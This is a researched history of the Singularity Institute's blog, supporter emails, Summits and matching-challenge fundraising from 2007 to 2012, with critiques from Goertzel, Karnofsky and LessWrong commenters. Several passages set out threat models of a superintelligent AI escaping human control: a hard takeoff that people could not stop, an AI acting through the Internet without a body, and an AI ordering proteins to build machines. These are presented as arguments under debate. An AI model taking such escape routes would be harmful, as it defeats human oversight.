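# The Singularity Institute's blog and update emails, 2007–2012

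## The launch of the blog and its first two years, 2007–2008

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American charity that worked on the risks of machines smarter than people. In May 2007 it launched an official blog at singinst.org/blog. Over the next several years it used the blog and emails to supporters to explain its ideas, advertise its annual conference, raise money and report on its work. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013 and moved the blog to intelligence.org.

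### The institute before the blog

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded SIAI on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In its tax filings, the institute gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for advanced AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as the system changes itself. In 2007 SIAI widened its purpose to include fostering a community of researchers working on safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

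The institute used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Possible routes included AI, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and computer emulation of scanned brains. The event mattered so much to SIAI because of the intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good put forward in the 1960s. A machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could do the same, and rapid self-improvement might follow. If so, a great deal would depend on the goals of the first such machine, and someone had to work out beforehand how to get them right.

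Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004 and focused mainly on fundraising and marketing. SIAI moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area the next year. There it gained the support of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who became its chief donor. Thiel matched other people's gifts up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and joined the advisory board in February 2006. That spring, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, credited Emerson with turning a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group.

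Until 2007 the institute reached its supporters through a news page on its website, an email bulletin and a mailing list called SL4. The list's name is short for "Shock Level Four", and its members discussed superintelligent AI, threats to human survival and transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology. Emerson sent the first issue of the bulletin to SL4 in May 2004 and planned to send a new one every two months. The operation was small. In *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) thanked five regular donors who together gave $280 a month, and asked for $10,000 in matching pledges to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. He also announced that SIAI was recruiting a team to build a Friendly AI, with two members confirmed so far, including Yudkowsky. The institute would not start the project until it had proof that the result would be good for humanity as a whole.

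People had to sign up for the bulletin or the list, or know where to find the news page. Other writers could link to a blog post and copy from it, and one did so within a day of the first report of the new blog.

### The launch

KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) reported the blog's opening on 28 May. The blog was to cover research and outreach updates, videos, articles, papers, events, the institute's goals, and news from AI and cognitive science. Fundraising was not on the list, although SIAI ran a $400,000 matching challenge that year. KurzweilAI had ties to the institute, as its founder, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, was on SIAI's board by January 2008.

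On 29 May an enthusiastic reader published *Intelligently Artificial* (2007), a personal blog post that reproduced much of an SIAI post called "5-min Singularity Intro". The wording matches a short talk that Yudkowsky wrote for a small conference and kept on his own website, so the SIAI post was his. He begins by claiming that intelligence is the source of technology, so using technology to raise intelligence creates a feedback loop. People with better brains design better brain-computer interfaces, and the next generation improves on those. An AI rewriting its own source code would be the purest case. Yudkowsky compares the situation to a pen balanced on one end, which falls the rest of the way once it tilts a little.

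The comparison with a falling pen assumes that each gain in intelligence makes the next one easier, which is what the argument has to show. A pen falls faster and faster because each degree of tilt strengthens the force tipping it over. Whether intelligence grows in the same way depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder, which Yudkowsky does not discuss in the talk. He spends the rest of his five minutes on what a fast-thinking AI might do, such as ordering proteins by email and using them to build molecular machines. He adds that all human minds fill one small dot in the space of possible minds, so it makes no sense to ask what "an AI" would do without specifying which one.

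Interviews were also a regular feature of the early blog. On 18 June 2007 it carried one with Aubrey de Grey, who led a foundation for research on ageing and advised SIAI. *SIAI Interview With Aubrey de Grey*, a post on Fight Aging!, linked to it but called work on longer life a better use of effort for the time being than work on strong AI. SIAI published such interviews as video with transcripts, and not all the interviewees were believers in the Singularity. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, was among the most cautious about how soon it might come.

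### "The Power of Intelligence"

The blog's oldest surviving post dates from 10 July 2007, though the de Grey interview shows that there were earlier ones. In it, Yudkowsky argued against a narrow idea of intelligence. He observed that many people associate the word with book learning, and picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date or a professor who would be lost outside a university. People who think of intelligence this way will see little to hope for or fear from a machine that has more of it.

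Yudkowsky answers with a story about evolution, which MIRI's copy of *The Power of Intelligence* preserves. Predators grow claws and their prey grows armour. Some species become poisonous and others come to tolerate the poison. Each keeps to its niche, and no weapon gives a lasting advantage. Then come the "Squishy Things", our ancestors, who have no armour, claws or venom. Yudkowsky plays a sensible observer of the time, who explains why they will never amount to much. They cannot excrete the steel they would need to cut stone, no animal's body gets hot enough to melt metal, and their fingers are far too big to manipulate DNA. Even if evolution could supply such powers, it would need thousands of millennia.

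These judgments were reasonable about bodies but turned out wrong, because people found indirect routes to each of these things. Yudkowsky then asks his readers why an AI on the Internet would need a robot body before it could do anything interesting. Doubters make the observer's mistake of counting limbs and ignoring the ability to work around the lack of them. He answers other objections in the same way. When people say that success takes charisma as well as intelligence, he replies that charisma also comes from the brain. When they say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that intelligence produced guns. When they ask where an AI would get money, he replies that human beings invented money. He uses "intelligence" to mean the general power that sets people apart from other animals, which is the ability to search among possible chains of cause and effect for one that leads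 to a goal.

Yudkowsky argues that the power of intelligence is hard to credit because it promises too many things at once. A voyage to Mars captures the imagination, but an offer that also includes a unified theory of physics, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and cures for cancer and ageing "just sounds wrong". (Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026.) Yet people have already used intelligence to cure smallpox, build aeroplanes and tame fire. Nobody can yet explain how intelligence works, but Yudkowsky sees this as a fact about our ignorance, not as evidence against its power.

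The story is a good reply to people who think a mind without hands is harmless, but SIAI needed more than that. The Squishy Things did have hands, there were many of them, and they passed on what they learned over thousands of generations, so no single brain cured smallpox. Yudkowsky doesn't address how much of the achievement belongs to the individual brain and how much to language, population size and accumulated culture, though this bears directly on what one machine could do in a short time. Human success also doesn't prove that anything far above human intelligence is possible or near. He says little here about Friendly AI beyond a closing remark that intelligence is far more dangerous than electricity.

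### "Three Major Singularity Schools"

The reader who copied out the "5-min Singularity Intro" in May ended by guessing at what SIAI meant by "Singularity". The word had several meanings, which Yudkowsky tried to sort out in a post that MIRI's archive dates to 30 September 2007. *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives each school a core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
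|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and people who judge by their own past expect too little of it | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
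| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make minds that are smarter still, which closes a loop of positive feedback | The feedback runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. A person can believe that change is speeding up, that it will lead to minds better than ours, and that those minds will improve themselves. The strong claims conflict, as Yudkowsky shows with an example. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. A believer in the strong event horizon must object that nobody can outguess a superhuman mind. A believer in the strong intelligence explosion must object that progress will run much faster than the curve once the minds doing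 the research work at the speed of transistors. These two believers also disagree with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell it out, since anyone who says a runaway process will end in superintelligence is predicting part of a future that the event horizon is supposed to make unpredictable.

Yudkowsky's own strong claim is the most exact of the three. He argues that, as in a chain reaction, each improvement in intelligence must trigger more than one further improvement of similar size on average. If that average is *k*, a first improvement leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements. The total is 10 if *k* is 0.9 and 100 if *k* is 0.99, and in both cases the process dies away. If *k* is above 1, the total grows until it reaches physical limits. The balanced-pen analogy assumes that *k* exceeds 1, but Yudkowsky offers no estimate of *k* and no evidence for that assumption.

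By his own account, he was mostly annoyed that people mixed up the schools. He was even more annoyed by readers who picked up none of them and invented a fourth meaning, in which some nerds expect an unspecified huge event and have made a religion of it. The distinction was useful to SIAI because its case for Friendly AI rests on the third school and does not depend on Kurzweil's curves. It was also slightly awkward, because Kurzweil, the first name listed under accelerating change, had helped to found the institute's conference.

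### The research programme and what became of it

Also in 2007, SIAI described its planned research in a blog post, known from long quotations that a reader later put on the community blog LessWrong under the title *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*. The plan had a practical half and a theoretical half. The practical half would use MOSES, a system that Moshe Looks had built for a doctorate at Washington University in 2006. MOSES evolves computer programs, using statistics about the successful ones to guide the search for better ones. SIAI proposed to apply MOSES to itself so that it would improve its own method of learning. The result would fall far short of human-level intelligence but would give researchers a real example of self-modifying software to study. The theoretical half would develop mathematics for formally analyzing advanced self-improving systems. SIAI wanted money for two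 research fellows, one for each half, and hoped that early progress would draw other scientists into a field that did not yet exist.

The reader who found the post, probably in 2011 judging by the staff mentioned in the replies, asked whether any of this had happened and why there was no timeline or progress report. Nobody in the discussion could point to a result from MOSES. One former visiting fellow answered that the practical work had been Ben Goertzel's, that SIAI had dropped it when he left, and that the people now in charge thought such experiments too unsafe. This answer was partly hearsay, but Goertzel had already published much the same account.

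Goertzel ran an AI company, Novamente, and was SIAI's director of research by August 2007. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he recalled that SIAI and Novamente had jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI from Novamente's code, in 2008. According to Timelines, eleven interns worked on it that summer with money from Google. Goertzel wrote that OpenCog was the only research he directed at the institute. SIAI's interest faded after Michael Vassar took over from Emerson as leader in early 2009, and Goertzel gave up his title in 2010. He remained an adviser and liked the institute's conferences.

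The "Scary Idea" of his title was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe will very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel had found no clear written argument for it, so he assembled one from things he had heard and read:

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them.
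3. Beyond a certain level an AGI is fairly likely to improve itself at great speed (a "hard takeoff"), and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design is highly likely to end in a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible but doubted the rest. Human values had changed a good deal over history and seemed robust to him. He expected a hard takeoff only after some system had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. The odds in the fourth premise would depend on features of AGI that nobody yet understood. He also doubted that safety could be proved, because a proof would depend on a theory of physics that might change and on a precise definition of "safe" that nobody had. He wanted researchers to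 build early systems such as artificial toddlers and video-game characters, study how they behave, and then decide on the next step.

That is similar to the MOSES half of the 2007 programme, and the people who replied on LessWrong were divided over the same approach. Some argued that nobody can design a safe aeroplane without first knowing how to make one fly, and that engineers could hardly have foreseen dangers such as flutter and spin on paper. Others answered that most ways of building AI, such as evolutionary methods, teach nothing about making it Friendly. If that is right, it is a direct objection to MOSES, which is an evolutionary method. SIAI's caution predated 2010, since Emerson had announced in 2004 that it would start no dangerous project without proof that it would turn out well. An experiment with a weak learning program need not break that rule, but by the former visiting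 fellow's account, the new leadership judged even that kind of work too unsafe. Goertzel similarly said in 2010 that SIAI's research group was attempting no practical work on AGI because of the Scary Idea.

SIAI may have lost donations because of its silence. One person in the discussion would have moved some donations to SIAI from VillageReach, a health charity, if they had known more about SIAI's work. Another offered to give $500 immediately if SIAI set a date by which the promised good news would arrive.

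### Announcing the Summits

Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, the institute's main public event, in 2006, with a first meeting at Stanford University. SIAI returned to its old mailing list, SL4, to announce the second. Emerson's *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA* (2007) was posted there on 12 August with a press release attached. Tickets cost $50, including two lunches and a reception, a price Emerson said he had kept low to attract a large audience. Thiel would host, and the 17 speakers included Norvig, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, Goertzel and Yudkowsky. Emerson told the press that he had created the Summit because only a small group of scientists knew the central issues.

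Bailey (2007), reporting for *Reason* magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, estimated that about 600 people came. The night before the event opened, a team from SIAI interviewed one of the speakers, the futurist Jamais Cascio, for the institute's website, as IEET noted in *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007).

The third Summit took place on 25 October 2008 at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose, with Vinge, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, on the bill. Yudkowsky advertised it in a blog post and asked readers not to be angry that "the registration costs actual money this year". He explained that past Summits had been "media successes" but not fundraising successes, and that Emerson was trying something different. Figures in the comments support this. SIAI and sponsors had paid the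 full $110,000 cost of the Stanford meeting, and the 2007 meeting had surely cost more, while its ticket sales brought in only $50,000. For 2008, Thiel and another donor agreed to add two dollars for every dollar of registration fees.

### Who wrote the posts

Yudkowsky wrote the "5-min Singularity Intro" and both of the longer essays. The research post reads as an institutional statement, and the quotations on LessWrong do not name an author. Goertzel is a plausible guess, given his title and the subject. Emerson signed the bulletin and the Summit invitation, but this does not show that he wrote for the blog. SIAI counted the blog as part of its outreach in a draft plan of January 2008, when Bruce Klein was its director of outreach.

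Michael Anissimov, the writer most closely associated with the blog in later years, is not on that plan's staff list. SIAI had named him advocacy director in April 2004, and Timelines does not make clear whether he then left and came back. There is no evidence that he helped run the blog in 2007 or 2008. He became media director in early 2009, around the time Emerson left and Vassar became president.

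## Fundraising, news and research outreach under Michael Anissimov, 2009–2011

Michael Vassar introduced himself on the blog as the institute's new president on 16 February 2009. In the post, which survives as MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), he asked donors, volunteers and aspiring researchers to contact him instead of Tyler Emerson. Vassar came from a music licensing firm, but he had supported SIAI since its founding and had helped to arrange its matching funds in 2007. He planned to build on the Summit and to increase research by both the institute and outside scholars. He also promised to tell supporters more about the research's progress, which readers were still asking for around 2011. He remained president until January 2012, according to Edge's *Michael Vassar*.

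Michael Anissimov, the new media director, already had an audience. In May the futurist blog Sentient Developments (2009) announced him as a guest writer. Danaylov (2010) reported in *Michael Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise* that Accelerating Future, the personal blog where Anissimov wrote as an independent futurist, had received over six million visits since 2006. The posts known to be his on SIAI's official blog are appeals for money, though he probably wrote many of its unsigned notices as well. He also co-organised the Summit from 2009 to 2012, according to *Michael Anissimov* (Anissimov, Grognor and PeerInfinity).

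### Announcements and new websites

On 12 December 2009 the blog announced The Uncertain Future, a website for forecasting AI. Vassar had written in February that only the interface remained to be finished. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) describes the site as an interactive application that uses structured probabilistic models to help people think through possible timelines for strong AI. Users could consult sample projections from experts in fields such as semiconductors and neuroscience. The site was meant to expose inconsistent beliefs. For example, someone who sees only one route to AI and gives it a 30% chance of working can't also put the chance of AI at 60%. Having readers commit to numbers was a change from Yudkowsky's 2007 essays, which had argued by story and analogy.

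Other posts advertised SIAI's connections. On 3 March 2010 the blog reported that Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, had joined the advisory board. Eleven days later, Wei Dai passed the news on to a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) recommended LessWrong to the list's members and told them that many people at SIAI had followed their discussions for years.

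One member replied with a serious objection to the intelligence explosion, arguing that designing a better mind is a search through a vast space of possibilities, guided only by rules of thumb. The objector said that such searches get stuck for long periods and give diminishing returns, and that no program that evolves its own rules of evolution has ever led to runaway improvement. In terms of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, each improvement would trigger fewer than one further improvement on average. Another member answered that a program that designs faster chips could run on them and design the next ones sooner. The objector accepted that events might speed up a great deal, but said that nobody could discuss exponential growth in intelligence without first defining how to measure it.

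In August 2011 the blog pointed readers to IntelligenceExplosion.com, which MIRI's *New Intelligence Explosion Website* (2011) calls an easy introduction for laymen and researchers. Luke Muehlhauser, soon to be the institute's executive director, had built the site. He announced it on LessWrong in *IntelligenceExplosion.com* (2011), explaining that he had modelled it on pages by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and asking readers for corrections. One reader offered to redesign it for free. Notices of the Summit often appeared in fundraising posts. The July 2011 appeal asked for money to stage that year's conference in New York and invited readers to register.

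### The matching challenges

In a matching challenge, large donors promise to add a dollar for every dollar that other people give before a deadline, up to a set total. SIAI had used challenge grants since at least 2004, when one raised $35,000, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blogger's copy of a Wikipedia article. The table lists its general fundraising drives from 2007 to January 2013, but not the special match on Summit registrations in 2008.

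| Drive | Dates | Backers | Match offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Matching Challenge | Opened May 2007 | Peter Thiel and others | At least $200,000, in a "$400,000" challenge | Unknown |
| Singularity Research Challenge | 23 December 2009 to 28 February 2010 | Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim, Robert Lecnik | $100,000 | Filled |
| Tallinn–Evans Challenge | To 20 January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans | $125,000 | Filled, $250,000 in all |
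| Summer Singularity Challenge | 22 July to 31 August 2011 | Nineteen, including Evans and Luke Nosek | $125,000 | Filled on 29 August, $250,000 in all |
| Winter fundraiser | 27 December 2011 to 20 February 2012 | None named | Apparently none; the goal was $100,000 | $143,048.84 from 101 donors |
| Summer Singularity Challenge | Filled by 21 August 2012 | Not named in the result | $150,000 | Filled, $300,000 in all |
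| Winter fundraiser | 6 December 2012 to 20 January 2013 | Not named in the result | $115,000 | Filled, $230,000 in all |

The 2007 figures are ambiguous. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* reported a $400,000 challenge backed by Thiel. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* quotes a backer, presumably Thiel, who had pledged $200,000. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* credits Vassar with raising a $200,000 challenge grant that summer. Either the $400,000 included the public's donations as well as the match, as the total for Thiel's 2006 match did, or the match consisted of two $200,000 pledges. No surviving post gives the outcome.

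SIAI filled every known match after that. It thanked its donors in MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* and, a year later, in MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011). The next drive succeeded two days early, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012) and MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) report that the last two matches were also filled. The five matches came to $615,000, which the institute could count as $1.23 million by including the donations that were matched.

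The 2011–12 winter drive doesn't seem to have matched donations. MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) asked for $100,000 by 20 January for a new website, research papers and a bigger Summit. The drive ended a month after that deadline, and MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) gives a single total and doesn't mention any backers.

SIAI announced that the Tallinn–Evans Challenge had raised $250,000 for its operations in 2011, half from the public and half from the backers. In a February 2011 interview, SIAI staff told Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the institute spent about $500,000 a year, so the challenge would have covered about six months. Four full-time salaries accounted for $226,000 of the yearly spending, including about $80,000 for Yudkowsky and $60,000 for Vassar. A programme for visiting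 fellows cost another $15,000 a month.

### How much of the match was new money

MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) told readers that a match would "double your impact". A gift does this only if it draws out money that the backers would otherwise have kept. Some backers would probably have given anyway. Evans, whom SIAI called a long-time donor, backed three challenges in less than two years. Even if the backers gave only what was matched, a gift draws out no extra money when other people would have filled the match without it. SIAI's deadlines weren't firm either. The last drive in the table ran to 20 January, although the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) had given its end date as 5 January.

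SIAI's yearly income weakly supports the doubters. Its gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, and the only match known from that year opened on December 23. Staff estimated income of $500,000 to $700,000 for the year to February 2011, which included the end of one challenge and the whole of another. If the matches had brought in a lot of new money, income would probably have risen more clearly. But the estimate is rough, and SIAI's chief operating officer, Amy Willey, told Karnofsky that receipts for 2010 would be higher than for 2009.

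Evidence also suggests that the challenges worked. In 2007, the backer quoted by Fight Aging! offered a further $50,000 only if donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days. In late February 2010, Anissimov wrote on the blog that the current drive was $11,840 short. After a reader copied the start of his post to LessWrong, dozens of people reported gifts there, many between $5 and $500. One commenter, torn between SIAI and research on ageing, wrote that the match had decided the choice and gave $900 more. Another counted 45 donors and $4,500 since the blog post went up.

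The summer 2011 drive seems to have had a similar rush. In the comments on the LessWrong post *2011 summer matching challenge success*, one donor recalled seeing less than $30,000 raised about two weeks before the end. Another wondered whether the surge had followed an announcement by Yudkowsky about new chapters of his Harry Potter fan fiction.

Small gifts also helped SIAI meet American tax rules, which expect a public charity to draw part of its support from the public and limit how much of a large donor's money counts towards that part. SIAI told supporters that its public support had to stay above 10%, and preferably reach a third, and that it was running short. A gift below 2% of its total support over four years counted in full. As of February 2011, Thiel alone had given $250,000 of the past year's income, between a third and a half of the total, so small gifts made it easier for SIAI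 to keep accepting his money.

The challenges probably brought in small donors and prompted others to give sooner, but the backers would have given a good share of their half anyway. The announced totals are therefore a fair count of what SIAI received, but they overstate how much the challenges added.

### The Tallinn–Evans appeal and its critics

MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* contains the fullest argument for giving from these years. It opens by asking whether the reader is interested in "optimal philanthropy", which it defines as getting the most expected future benefit to humanity from each dollar. It argues that an intelligence explosion could change the world as much as human intelligence has, for better or worse, so working towards a good outcome is an extraordinary chance to make a difference, and that SIAI exists to do that work.

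The appeal then lists what SIAI had done. Its researchers and representatives had given over a dozen presentations in 2010, the Summit had drawn more than 600 people, and a book on rationality had reached a first draft. The appeal ends with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, who expected people to hand over control of history to machines within the century and thought they would have only one chance to get this right. He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously, so he chose to follow SIAI "across 10 time zones".

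By the appeal's own standard, the value of a dollar is the value of a good outcome multiplied by how much the dollar raises the chance of getting it. SIAI says a lot about the value of a good outcome but doesn't estimate how much a dollar raises the chance of one. Presentations and attendance figures show that the staff were busy, but not that the danger had shrunk. Tallinn's endorsement is better evidence, since he was putting up his own money, though he praises the institute's seriousness and not its results.

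Karnofsky had raised this problem some months earlier. In *Singularity Summit*, a mid-2010 GiveWell post, he agreed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but did not think SIAI was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he compared such appeals to "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands money and tells a story that is almost certainly false, but with stakes so huge that a simple calculation favours paying.

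The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that small probabilities are often worth acting on. One vote in an American swing state has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't usually consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save about seven lives on average, counting only people already alive. Beckstead thought a lifetime of well-chosen donations could plausibly do that much.

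Karnofsky answered that he didn't object to low odds in themselves. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but he had no figure he could trust for SIAI's chance of success. Beckstead suggested that one can be confident the odds are above some minimum without knowing them exactly. That argument works fairly well for the existence of a danger but less well for the effect of a donation because, as another commenter pointed out, a charity could also make the danger worse.

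When Karnofsky interviewed SIAI in February 2011, the staff agreed with him that people should not donate on the basis of a Pascal's Mugging. They told him that Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas and had found none. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his mind, but he also wanted achievements that outsiders could judge, such as patents, publications or commercial software. SIAI replied that it was trying to publish more, but that releasing generally useful knowledge about building AGI could be dangerous. Karnofsky suggested harmless fields such as speech recognition and translation.

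The staff also said they had no immediate plans for more funding. SIAI had finished the Tallinn–Evans drive only weeks before, and it opened the next one in July. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that SIAI had since implied it could use more money but had not explained how. He set out his objections at length later that year.

### The debate on LessWrong

Kaj Sotala, a former visiting fellow, reposted the whole Tallinn–Evans appeal on LessWrong and recommended SIAI's new papers. He wrote that the institute was finally getting its "paper-writing machinery into gear" and that donors should help it along. In one exchange in the comments, about whether there was any evidence for the institute's claims, a supporter answered that the human brain proves intelligence to be physically possible. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks AI can never exist, but it is irrelevant to what a donation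 to SIAI would achieve.

Members had discussed how much to give in the earlier thread, in February 2010. One reported giving 22.5% of his gross income that year. A student asked whether to donate now or pay off loans first, and another member relayed Vassar's answer that the institute's preference for money now over money later was greater than the interest on a student loan. Several people discussed the economist Steven Landsburg's argument that a small donor should support only one charity. If a dollar does the most good at charity A, and the donor's gift is too small to change that, the next dollar does the most good there too.

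One commenter admitted he would still want to give half his money elsewhere, in case his fear of AI was irrational in some way he hadn't noticed, though he could find no mathematical reason to treat that doubt differently from any other. Organisations that gain influence from the number of their members were a better exception, because a token gift to them may be worthwhile. Yudkowsky accepted Landsburg's argument but said he seldom pressed it, because he assumed most people's willingness to give was fragile.

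### What the 2010 challenge paid for

The drive that closed in February 2010 let donors choose what to fund. MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009) explained that a fully funded proposal would become an active project that SIAI was publicly committed to. Many proposals would not go ahead without earmarked gifts.

*SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a post on a blog about reducing suffering, reproduced the budget for one planned paper on anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist to observe anything. SIAI wanted $5,960, including $1,400 for travel and conference fees and $4,560 for 1.9 months of a researcher's time at $2,400 a month. Anyone who gave at least $1,000 could propose a new topic to Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute. The blogger was already funding an unfinished series of papers on what AI might mean for the suffering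 of wild animals.

Few donors took up the offer. When the total reached $100,000, $78,455 of it was in the general fund. One person gave €35 towards a paper on collective action and AI risk, which did not raise enough money. The donor had known that the €35 would then go to the general fund.

In 2011 someone asked on LessWrong what had become of the papers, and Carl Shulman, an SIAI researcher, went through the list. Only two had received full earmarked funding. A paper on the coherence of human goals had appeared at an AGI conference in 2010, and one on the economics of software minds had gone to a philosophy conference, though donors had not funded it. The paper on collective action had been submitted to an academic volume. One on containing superintelligence had been accepted by a conference that was then cancelled. An outside author never delivered a paper on AI risk as philanthropy,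 and the person who took over had not finished it. Shulman blamed the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's projects will take, and said that the planned system for reporting progress had "failed badly".

His list shows that the money led to research, though most of it was late. SIAI had used the blog to promise a public commitment to each funded project and to announce that the drive had succeeded, but donors had to ask for an account of the results, which came in a comment on another website.

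### The rationality camp and the theft

SIAI's July 2011 appeal listed a "wildly successful Rationality Minicamp" among its recent achievements, but didn't describe what the camp had achieved or give readers any measure of success to check. A LessWrong member objected that the claim rested on the blog's word and a few participants' self-reports. He asked how anyone would know if the camp had failed, and whether the people there would admit it. He also complained that he had seen no attempt to repeat it. SIAI had told Karnofsky in February that a longer "Rationality Bootcamp" would run from June to mid-August, which partly answers that last complaint but doesn't show that the first camp worked.

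SIAI also lost roughly $118,000 to theft in 2009, more than the match it offered that December. It did not mention the loss in its appeals of December 2009, winter 2010–11 or July 2011, though it may have told donors in a private email or in a post that has since disappeared.

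## Monthly reports, newsletters and the change of name, 2011–2013

Luke Muehlhauser became SIAI's executive director in November 2011, seven months after starting there as an intern. He often heard supporters say they had no idea what the institute was doing. In MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), he quoted one who admired its mission but was "in the dark" about its work, and he admitted that SIAI had communicated its progress badly. People who asked about the MOSES experiments, or about the papers from the 2010 drive, had made a similar complaint. Muehlhauser responded with a strategic plan, public question-and-answer sessions and a monthly report.

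### The strategic plan and the questions

Muehlhauser spent over a hundred hours on the strategic plan as an intern, working with everyone at the institute, and the board ratified it. SIAI announced the plan on its blog on 26 August 2011 and invited comments. The post survives as MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011).

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) has 20 numbered goals, none with a deadline, under three strategies: solving research problems in Friendly AI, gathering people and money, and running the organisation better. Some goals are easy to check, such as publishing tax returns, a whistleblower policy and independently audited accounts, and expanding to five independent board members. Others are much looser, such as communicating "more regularly" with donors.

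SIAI also planned to hand its rationality training to another organisation so it could concentrate on Friendly AI. In the comments on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, a LessWrong reader thanked the institute warmly but asked why, by the same reasoning, it was not giving up the Singularity Summit.

Within hours of his appointment, Muehlhauser asked LessWrong for questions, which he answered on camera. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he responded to a question about SIAI's lack of rigour by saying that he had once wanted the institute to publish in mainstream journals but had changed his mind. He said that journals took between four months and two years to publish a paper, that revisions took dozens of hours, and that more people read blog posts. He estimated that SIAI had 30 to 40 papers' worth of finished ideas and nobody to write them up. This is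 a fair account of how much time journals take from a small team, but it leaves out that they give donors a judgment of the work from outside the institute.

He also estimated that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction had brought in a fifth to a quarter of the money in the 2011 matching challenge. Donors had wondered about its contribution that summer.

### The first progress report

The December 2011 report has about twenty entries, most of which name the people who did the work. The table lists the main entries.

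| Entry | What SIAI reported | What a donor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Winter fundraiser | Over $40,000 raised, $60,000 to go | The final total |
| Singularity Summit 2012 | Ten confirmed speakers, all named | The programme in October |
| Research articles | Progress on three papers | Whether they appeared |
| Unpublished research | Work on eleven topics "and more" | One LessWrong post on decision theory |
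| Rationality spin-off | Lessons tested; launch expected in late 2012 or early 2013 | Whether it launched on time |
| Google advertising | Donated advertising up from $10,000 to $40,000 a month | Very little, as SIAI gave no figures for visitors or gifts |
| Thank-you notes | Personal notes from Anissimov to hundreds of past donors | Whether they had received one |
| Finances | A new treasurer; the 2010 tax return finished | The tax return |
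| Meetings | Conversations with "dozens" of advisers, supporters and collaborators | Nothing |

The advertising was worth $480,000 a year at Google's prices, nearly as much as the institute's annual spending. But SIAI could use it only for advertisements, and its value depended on what people did after they clicked. The entry on finances is also weaker than it looks. SIAI told readers that the treasurer, Jesse Liptrap, was an outsider who would watch its money closely, but it also called him a long-time donor and friend. It did not mention the 2009 theft, an obvious reason to want such oversight.

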